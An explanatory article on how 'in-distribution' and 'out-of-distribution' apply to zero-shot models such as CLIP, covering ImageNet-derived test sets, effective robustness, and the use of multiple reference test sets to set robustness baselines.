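# Defining distribution shift for models with no fixed reference distribution

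## What do "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" mean?

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later test or use it on. For example, a model that sorts photographs learns from one set of labelled photographs and then has to label new ones. The model's error on a held-back test set is a good guide to its future error if the new photographs come from the same source as the training set, but may be a poor one if they don't. Researchers call test data from the training source in-distribution (ID) and test data from any other source out-of-distribution (OOD). These labels make sense only relative to specified training data. For years nobody had to specify it, because the models under comparison had nearly always learned from the same dataset.

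### Two distributions and how they can differ

A distribution here assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input x (such as a photograph or a sentence) and a label y. Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, P, and test examples from the evaluation distribution, Q. The traditional way to test a model is to split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so that P and Q are the same. A shift is any difference between P and Q. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, defines it as a difference between the joint probabilities p(x, y) of two datasets.

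*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a team that trains a model in August to recognise pneumonia from the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in one week of January. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have, but the jump alone does not show how many patients are really ill or whether the model is still accurate. Correcting the model requires some assumption about what P and Q still have in common.

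The usual assumptions factor the joint probability as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given that input. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of fruit might have to label pencil drawings of fruit. Drawings are rare in P and make up Q, but the correct label for a drawing of a lemon is "lemon" under both. Because the correct labels don't change, a fall in accuracy is evidence of a fault in the model rather than in the test. Research on OOD performance considers covariate shift more often than any other kind, according to Hupkes and colleagues.

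Papers use "label shift" to mean different things, so readers have to check the formula. For Lipton and colleagues, it means that the frequencies of the labels, p(y), change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. In an epidemic, more people have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray. This is not covariate shift, because p(y|x) changes too, and a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which others call concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) refers to a shift in the label distribution when a test contains objects from classes that the model never learned.

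Knowing that P and Q differ does not tell us how much accuracy a model will lose. Classical theory shows that the gap between a model's accuracy on P and on Q can be no larger than some distance between the two distributions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that such limits are loose and permit almost any result unless the distance is small. Most of what researchers know about shift therefore comes from testing many models on pairs of test sets, especially ImageNet and its variants.

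### ImageNet and the tests derived from it

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. Its influence came from an annual contest that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every group used the same training data and the same test, so their methods could be compared directly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports that the winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. A trained human's error rate on the same task is about 5%.

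Scores like these raised the question of how much worse the models would do on other pictures of the same things. In 2019 and 2020, researchers built several test sets that kept all or some of ImageNet's categories but changed the images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as its documentation allowed. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images from a similar period, gave the original instructions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 10,000 new images. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. Chance could not explain the drop, since the sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point. Years of tuning to the old test set could not explain it either, because the ranking of the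 models barely changed and the newer, more accurate ones tended to lose less. The remaining explanation was a small difference in distribution that made the new images slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. Later work has disputed the size of the effect, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and others that puts the true drop below 3.6%. Either way, details of how people select images can be enough to cause a distribution shift.

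The other tests deliberately depart from ImageNet. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the search to black and white, and removed the wrong results by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class, 50,000 in all, and filled some gaps with flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled 12% of these images correctly. Recht and colleagues measured its accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images at 56.5%.

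ImageNet-R (for "renditions") has 30,000 images from 200 of the ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and embroidery. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) could say exactly why these counted as shifted, because ImageNet's instructions had asked annotators for photographs only, with no paintings or drawings. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of those 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

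ImageNet tends to show objects in conventional ways, such as a chair upright, in a room, from the front. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* to avoid these habits of photography. They had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and gathered 50,000 images. The performance of ImageNet models fell by 40 to 45% on the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

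Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A differently, by selecting images that a model gets wrong. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and elsewhere, and removed every image that a pair of ResNet-50 networks got right. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter. A second filter for variety left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those by hand. The finished set holds 7,500 unaltered photographs, on which people score about 90% and another network, DenseNet-121, scores about 2%. The team also measured the shift with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images using features extracted by a neural network. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A.

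All five of these contain what Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered existing pictures to test robustness. The best-known synthetic shift is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation images and applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. A program produced the damage, so the difference from the reference distribution is known exactly. The distinction between natural and synthetic shifts matters in practice because Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

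In every case, the claim that the test is OOD depends on knowing what ImageNet contains. The test makers knew which kinds of images it included and left out, so they could choose or create different ones. Two of the teams also set rules to keep their test images out of training. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that networks should not be trained on their corruptions. Barbu and colleagues forbade any training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around each image so that people could use reverse image search to check whether a training set contained it. Such rules work as long as people choose training images deliberately, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may learn from sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs that nobody decided to include.

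### CLIP and its training data

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is such a model. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs collected from public sources on the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they used 500,000 search queries, built mainly from words and article titles in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. Nobody sorted the images into categories, because the text already accompanying each image served as its label.

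The model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both kinds of embedding share one space, so one can measure how close an image is to a text. Each training batch contains N real image-text pairs, which give N × N possible pairings. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the N² − N false pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion false pairs per batch. A caption only has to fit its image better than the other captions in the batch do, so its exact wording does not have to be predictable from the image.

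This training makes it possible to classify images without any further learning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The user writes a caption for each class name in the task, such as "a photo of a lemon". The text encoder turns the captions into embeddings, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the model picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's. Averaging over several phrasings of the caption improves accuracy a little. For a different task, the user changes the list of names. Researchers call this a zero-shot model because it never trains on the task's own dataset. Zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on, and it was much more accurate on shifted tests than ImageNet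 models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Researchers who study what training data contributes often use two other web datasets of images with text, YFCC100M and LAION. YFCC100M, published by Yahoo, contains about 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences (*YFCC100M*, 2015). Much of the accompanying text is useless for training because it consists of automatic file names or camera settings. When Radford and colleagues kept only the images with an English title or description, 15 million photographs remained, about as many as in the full ImageNet. LAION is a public collection of image-text pairs. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on versions of both datasets, YFCC-15M and LAION-15M.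 Neither dataset is completely unrelated to ImageNet, and YFCC100M even shares a source with it, since ImageNet's collectors also searched Flickr.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test is not enough to compare how two models handle shift, because a better model tends to score higher on every test. Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 points for the first.

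Their solution was to ask what shifted accuracy one should expect from a model's standard accuracy, and to credit a model only with what it achieves beyond that. In the notation of Wortsman and colleagues, Acc_ref(f) is the accuracy of model f on the reference test, usually ImageNet, and Acc_shift(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)),

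where β is a baseline function that predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy. To find β, one tests a large number of ordinary models on both sets, plots each as a point, and fits a line through the points. The line is straight on the logit scale, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so a straight line on the ordinary scale would sooner or later predict the impossible. The logit stretches both ends of the range without limit and removes the problem. Written out, β(a) = expit(w · logit(a) + b), where w is the slope, b the intercept, and expit the inverse of logit.

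Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline models lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.6 on the logit scale, and a new model scores 75% on the reference test. The logit of 0.75 is ln 3, or 1.099. Adding the intercept gives 0.499, and expit converts that to 62.2%, the expected accuracy on the shifted test for a model with that reference score. If the new model scores 70% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 70 − 62.2 = 7.8 points. If it scores 62.2%, its effective robustness is zero, even though its accuracy has fallen by nearly 13 points. The formula that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, on the ordinary scale, gives a similar prediction of about 63% for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet.

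The method needs a tight trend, which often exists. Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted their results on a scale very similar to the logit. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. But on a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. When the points scatter this widely, β has no predictive value and effective robustness has no clear meaning.

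A high ρ also doesn't mean a model is good, because a change in training can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore report relative robustness as well, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. On one test built from video frames, networks hardened against adversarial attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the hardening lowered the shifted accuracy of ResNet-50 networks by an average of 8.5 points.

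The comparison also assumes that all the models learned from the same dataset and that this dataset matches the reference test. Shi and colleagues note that a single reference test reflects in-distribution performance only under those conditions. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 models trained only on the ImageNet contest data, then plotted other models against it, including 30 trained on much more data. Among the more accurate networks, the main cases above the line came from these 30. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes stood 2.1 points above it, and several pretrained on a billion Instagram images stood 1.5 points above. Such models may cope better with unfamiliar images, or the test images may have been less unfamiliar to them, and the formula for ρ cannot distinguish these explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues faced the same problem with ImageNet-R, where pretraining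 on Instagram could help. They did not count it as comparable pretraining because Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excludes.

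## Why do these terms fit zero-shot models badly?

In their experiments on CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues called ImageNet the "reference distribution" and each test that other researchers had derived from it a "shifted distribution". They explain in a footnote that they avoided the customary terms, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD), because some of the models they studied were zero-shot. Those models have not trained on ImageNet, so it would be imprecise to call ImageNet in-distribution.

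Calling ImageNet OOD for CLIP would be no safer, because CLIP very probably learned from many ordinary photographs of the same things. OpenAI gathered CLIP's training images with search terms that included entries from WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. Radford and colleagues note that "zero-shot" had usually referred in computer vision to categories absent from training, and they widen it to cover datasets absent from training. A zero-shot model in this wider sense may therefore have learned from thousands of captioned photographs of lemons before anyone tests it on a lemon from ImageNet.

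### Three roles of a reference dataset

For the image classifiers of the 2010s, ImageNet was both the source of the training data and the target, meaning the distribution on which developers wanted high accuracy. It also provided the baseline, since researchers used models trained only on ImageNet to determine what accuracy to expect on a shifted test. For CLIP, no single dataset fills all three roles.

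| Model | Is ImageNet a source of its training data? | Is ImageNet the target of its training? | Can ImageNet models serve as its baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained only on ImageNet | Yes, the only one | Yes | Yes, and it helps to set the baseline |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | Yes, after 400 million web pairs | Yes, during fine-tuning | Yes |
| Zero-shot CLIP | No | No | Yes |

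Wortsman and colleagues define the reference distribution as the target for fine-tuning, which makes it a property of the whole experiment. Zero-shot CLIP has no such target, but the study compares it with fine-tuned copies of CLIP and so evaluates all of them on the same tests.

One can still compute effective robustness for zero-shot CLIP, because the baseline function β comes from other models. But neither test set comes from a dataset that CLIP trained on, so a positive value doesn't show how far either test set is from its training data.

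Miller and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet and, without further training, had them classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They reasoned that such a model should have no advantage on CIFAR-10 over a shifted version of it, because it was trained on neither. As they expected, these models departed from the line relating the two accuracies for models trained on CIFAR-10, and came closer to equal accuracy on both tests. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from specialising in the training distribution. But two CLIP models, which had not trained on CIFAR-10 either, were only slightly above the line. Leaving a dataset out of training removes one reason for a model to do better on it, but the pretraining data may still resemble one test more than the other.

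The distinction between zero-shot and trained models is also less clear than it appears in the table. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it, which they call unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. A model can also classify zero-shot after training on ImageNet's own pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) includes CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs paired with text. These models match images to captions just as the original CLIP does, but like ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and unlike CLIP models trained on large web datasets, they are not robust to the tests derived from ImageNet.

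### CLIP's accuracy before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues report the accuracy, in per cent, of four versions of one large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px. The first is the zero-shot model, which has no ImageNet training. For the second, Radford and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet. The third has every weight fine-tuned. The fourth, which Wortsman and colleagues propose, averages the weights of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models.

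| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
| New final layer | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

Zero-shot CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a test made of paintings, toys and other renditions. These scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they don't show that renditions are closer to CLIP's training data than ImageNet's photographs are. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes partly so that any mistake would be glaring, and partly to spare annotators from having to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.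 ResNet-50's accuracy rises from about 76% on all of ImageNet to 92.1% on photographs from these 200 classes. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each shifted test with ImageNet images from the same classes only.

Comparing two models on the same test avoids this problem. ResNet-50 matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but labels only 36.1% of the renditions correctly. This gap is a real difference between the models, whatever its cause.

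Even with matched classes, accuracy would not measure distance, because it also depends on how hard the task is. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an example. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data, found almost no images like these, and describe MNIST as truly out-of-distribution for CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP still labels 88% of the digits correctly, about the same as its score on ImageNet-R. That is a poor result for a task with only ten simple classes, and a basic statistical classifier does better using the raw pixels.

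As the lower rows of the table show, training the new final layer on ImageNet raises accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, which copied ImageNet's procedure, but lowers it on the other four tests. Radford and colleagues had expected a result like this because a model that never trained on a dataset cannot exploit patterns that hold only there, such as a background that happens to go with a certain class. It can still exploit patterns that its pretraining data shares with the test. They did not claim to know whether this explains their results. Still, "in-distribution" marks a real difference for the fine-tuned models, since their gains are concentrated on ImageNet and its closest copy.

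Other versions of CLIP are harder to classify. Radford and colleagues also trained final layers on between 1 and 128 labelled images per class. With 16 per class, the model matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is less robust, and its robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models fades as the number of images grows. The averaged model is also hard to classify, because half of the mixture comes from a model that never trained on ImageNet. To use the labels ID and OOD, one has to decide how much ImageNet training makes ImageNet in-distribution, which isn't necessary with "reference" and "shifted".

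### A question-answering study that kept the old labels

Four of the researchers who had avoided "ID" and "OOD" in 2021 used the terms again in a study of language models, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022). The team tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. In each, the model has to answer a question after being given a passage. The reference was SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 datasets draw on sources such as Amazon reviews, medical articles, film plots and school textbooks.

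The study calls SQuAD in-distribution and the other datasets out-of-distribution. These labels are accurate for most of the models, which were fine-tuned on SQuAD's training questions. The paper makes an exception for zero-shot models, which get only the passage and the question. It lists zero-shot inference among its "adaptation" methods for consistency, while noting that these models see no SQuAD data. Other models used in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples from SQuAD but the model's weights do not change. These examples influence the models' answers but are not training data in the usual sense.

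The team scored answers with F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, and fitted the baseline to the fully fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models of different sizes and architectures followed a single trend, and methods designed to increase robustness did not lift models above it. Zero-shot and in-context models were well above it. The best model on SQuAD beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points there, but their average scores on the other datasets were about equal. The effective robustness of GPT models fell as the team increased the number of SQuAD examples used for fine-tuning from 16 to 1,024, which is much the same pattern as with CLIP and ImageNet.

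The 15 datasets labeled "OOD" differ greatly. One consists of new questions on Wikipedia articles, and every model did nearly as well on it as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from Google searches, the zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage, except for two large ones, GPT-J and OPT 175B. Awadalla and colleagues note that they used only one reference dataset and that the architectures they compared had different pretraining data. The paper's wording is accurate because it makes an exception for zero-shot models, but a reader who sees only a chart with SQuAD marked "in-distribution" would get the wrong idea about those models.

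### "In-distribution" as a list of class names

The same words have another meaning in research on OOD detection. An OOD detector flags images that belong to none of the classes a classifier can choose from, so that the classifier does not label a tree as a bird. In older work, the classifier learned its classes from labelled pictures, so the listed classes were the ones in the training data. CLIP needs only the class names, and *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this to define a new task, in which a detector gets only a list of class names and must assign each image to a listed class or flag it as OOD. The paper keeps the traditional term "seen" for the listed classes, even though the detector gets no training images of them.

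Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, are explicit that the task defines the ID classes and that the pretraining data has no part in the definition. Their detector shows how this works. It starts from the similarities that CLIP already uses to classify, where s_i(x) is the similarity between image x and the caption for class i, out of K classes. The score is

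S(x) = max_i [ exp(s_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all K classes and the constant τ controls how much the score rewards small differences in similarity. The score is high when one caption fits the image much better than the others do. The detector accepts the image as ID if S(x) reaches a threshold, which one might set so that 95% of the images from the listed classes pass. CLIP's training affects the embeddings, but the right answer for each image depends only on the list.

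More recent work uses the same definition. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, call an image in-distribution if it belongs to one of the classes in a given set of labels, Y_in. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines an image with true label y as OOD if y ∉ Y_in. In one of Ming and colleagues' tests, for example, dogs are on the list and wolves are not, so a photograph of a wolf is OOD even if CLIP was trained on many photographs of wolves. If someone adds "wolf" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution for the same model. A survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, concludes that the conventional definition, which compares test data with training data, cannot describe this task.

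The same image can be OOD under one meaning and ID under the other. In robustness research, a painting of a lemon from ImageNet-R is OOD because ImageNet contains photographs. In OOD detection, it is ID if "lemon" is on the list. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule and adds pictures from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 to its ID test images. "Performance on OOD data" can therefore mean labeling unusual lemons correctly in one paper and rejecting things that are not lemons in another.

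A definition by class names can at least be checked without access to the training data, by looking at the image. Researchers have not always done this, and a detector can get a worse score for correctly accepting images that belong to an ImageNet class. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual inspection of datasets commonly used as OOD tests for ImageNet. In the samples from Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images belonged to an ImageNet class, as did 25.6% in Textures. Their own check of a third dataset, SUN, gave 26.2%.

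The definition also leaves out how familiar the listed classes are to the model. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had to introduce a separate term, "zero-shot shift", for ID images that are far from CLIP's training distribution, such as satellite pictures and close-ups of textures. On textures, a small network trained on the listed classes was much better than zero-shot CLIP at rejecting similar unlisted classes. They did not compare these images with CLIP's training data, so their claim that the images are far from that data rests on how unusual the images are and on CLIP's weak results.

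### Choosing between the names

"Reference" and "shifted" are better terms for comparing CLIP with ImageNet classifiers. They are accurate for every model in the comparison, whereas the column heading "ID accuracy" is inaccurate for zero-shot CLIP. Researchers can also keep the same tests and the same baseline.

The neutral names do not, however, indicate how far a test is from the data a model learned from. ImageNet-R and the WILDS tests of satellite and wildlife pictures are all shifted tests, but Wortsman and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP scores below 30% on the WILDS tests. The word "shifted" does not help explain why CLIP does worse on them than on ImageNet-R, because it compares each test with a dataset that zero-shot CLIP never trained on. Writers also have to name the reference, since Shi and colleagues found that using several reference tests can change which models look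 robust. *Interpreting CLIP* calls ImageNet the "source distribution", which is less neutral because it suggests a source of training data. To describe a test's distance from CLIP's own training data, writers have to measure it or use a name based on pretraining.

The older labels are still useful when fine-tuning supplies a real reference distribution. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) relies on them in a theoretical argument about a simple model that multiplies an input by a matrix B to get features and then applies a final layer. Fine-tuning changes B only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning inputs, so for a direction u at right angles to all of these, the features Bu stay as they were after pretraining. Meanwhile, the final layer adapts to the features that did change. If a new input lies largely along u, the final layer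 no longer suits its features, and the error can be high even though the error on the fine-tuning distribution is low. Here "in-distribution" has an exact meaning, the space spanned by the fine-tuning data, and calling this space a "reference" would leave out the fact that the model was trained on data from it.

Current papers on fine-tuning CLIP use the labels this way. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) calls the fine-tuning dataset "ID", and *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tunes on ImageNet and treats ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch as OOD tests. This usage is sound as long as the writer names the fine-tuning data. For example, ImageNet-Sketch is OOD relative to the ImageNet data used for fine-tuning, even if the model's pretraining data contained many sketches.

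## Does the choice of reference test set change which model looks robust?

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on a shifted test set with the accuracy predicted from its performance on a reference test set. When some of the models were not trained on ImageNet, the choice of reference set can change which models look robust. Shi and colleagues showed this with two groups of models whose ranking reverses when the reference set changes.

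### Two references and two rankings

The team compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs with usable text. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a close copy of ImageNet.

ImageNet has its own test set for the ImageNet models, but YFCC has no class labels, so the team had to build a test set for the YFCC models. They compared each photograph's tags with ImageNet's class names and labelled the photograph only if its tags matched exactly one class. From every class with at least 100 labelled photographs, they kept 50 out of training, which gave a test set of 22,550 images in 451 classes. A program assigned all the labels, so some are probably wrong. For example, a photograph tagged "jaguar" may show a car. Each comparison used only the classes that occur in all the test sets involved.

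The team then plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet. Each group of models formed its own straight line on the logit scale. Except at very low accuracies, the YFCC line was higher, meaning that a YFCC model did better on ImageNet-V2 than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. Earlier studies had treated gaps like this as real gains in robustness and attributed them to the pretraining data. But when the team plotted the same models' ImageNet-V2 scores against accuracy on the YFCC test instead, the ImageNet line was mostly higher.

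The reversal happens because models tend to do worse on a reference test set that doesn't match their training data. A low reference score lowers the expected accuracy on the shifted test, so the model can exceed it more easily.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that accuracy on a shifted test depends equally on accuracy on two references, x and y:

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.5 logit(x) + 0.5 logit(y) − 0.5.

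Model A scores 75% on x and 50% on y, and model B scores 50% on x and 75% on y. The logits of 75% and 50% are 1.099 and 0, so the right-hand side of the formula is 0.049 for both models, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 51.2%. To compute effective robustness from one reference, we also need a baseline, and we use models that score equally well on x and y. For these models, the formula reduces to logit(shifted accuracy) = logit(reference accuracy) − 0.5, which predicts a shifted accuracy of 64.5% for a model with 75% on the reference and 37.8% for a model with 50%.

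| Model | Accuracy on x | Accuracy on y | Accuracy on shifted test | Effective robustness, reference x | Effective robustness, reference y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | 51.2% | about −13 points | about +13 points |
| B | 50% | 75% | 51.2% | about +13 points | about −13 points |

Each model looks robust when judged against the reference set on which it does worse. Someone who published only the column for x would conclude that B was trained better, although both models do equally well on the shifted test.

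### Replacing the line with a plane

Shi and colleagues propose using one reference for each training dataset and predicting shifted accuracy from all of them together. With two references, the baseline function becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two references. Ordinary least squares finds the weights w_x and w_y and the intercept b. On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. The effective robustness of model f is then

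ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_1(f), Acc_2(f)).

In the invented example, the formula for shifted accuracy is itself the plane, so A and B both get a value of zero.

Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of the two accuracies. To get them, the team trained some models on between 5% and 50% of a dataset and others on mixtures of two datasets in various proportions. The team used all of these models in setting the baseline, so no single kind of training data served as the standard.

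The first comparison used 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. The researchers matched some of ImageNet's classes to CIFAR-10's ten so that the ImageNet models could be tested on CIFAR images. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2, a shifted version of CIFAR-10. Adding an ImageNet reference reduced this to 0.56 points and lowered the average prediction error across all 148 models from 2.22 to 0.95 points. Miller and colleagues had earlier found that ImageNet models seemed to have an advantage on such tests, but most of it disappears when the prediction also uses ImageNet accuracy.

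The team then compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M and on LAION-15M. They built the LAION reference test set the same way as the YFCC one, except that they searched whole captions for class names because LAION has no tags. The LAION test set has 20,400 images in 408 classes. The table gives the CLIP models' average effective robustness in percentage points.

| Shifted test | YFCC models, ImageNet reference | YFCC models, both references | LAION models, ImageNet reference | LAION models, both references |
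|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

With ImageNet as the only reference, the LAION models averaged 11 points more effective robustness than the ImageNet models, which averaged −5.05. With both references, the difference was 0.02 points. It was this small partly because the LAION models still did somewhat better than predicted on ObjectNet and somewhat worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and these results offset each other in the average.

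Some improvement in fit was inevitable, because a second predictor can never make a least-squares fit worse and the models being evaluated were among those used to set the baseline. The better fit on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence, since ImageNet accuracy alone already explained 99% of the variation there. The improvement on ImageNet-R is far too large to dismiss in this way. Among the 107 models in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, and the two references together explained 98%.

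### Models that did not help to set the baseline

As a stricter check, Shi and colleagues applied the finished plane to new models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Some of these had trained on LAION-400M, the collection from which LAION-15M was randomly sampled. When accuracy was predicted from ImageNet alone, the LAION-400M models beat the prediction by 39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 38.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch. When it was predicted from both references, the differences were 7.5 and −1.3 points. The average difference over the four shifted tests fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points. The plane therefore predicts the accuracy of much stronger models fairly well, although 7.5 points on ImageNet-R is not negligible. For OpenCLIP models trained on YFCC, the average difference fell from 6.0 to 1.3 points.

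The results for fine-tuned models are more mixed. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of −1.3 points with ImageNet as the only reference and +2.0 with both references, so adding a second reference can also make a model look more robust. For models that averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as Wortsman and colleagues had proposed, adding the second reference lowered effective robustness from 8.3 points to 4.7, though on ImageNet-Sketch they were still 10.2 points above the prediction. For SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with training that needs no captions, it fell from 10.6 points to 3.2 on YFCC.

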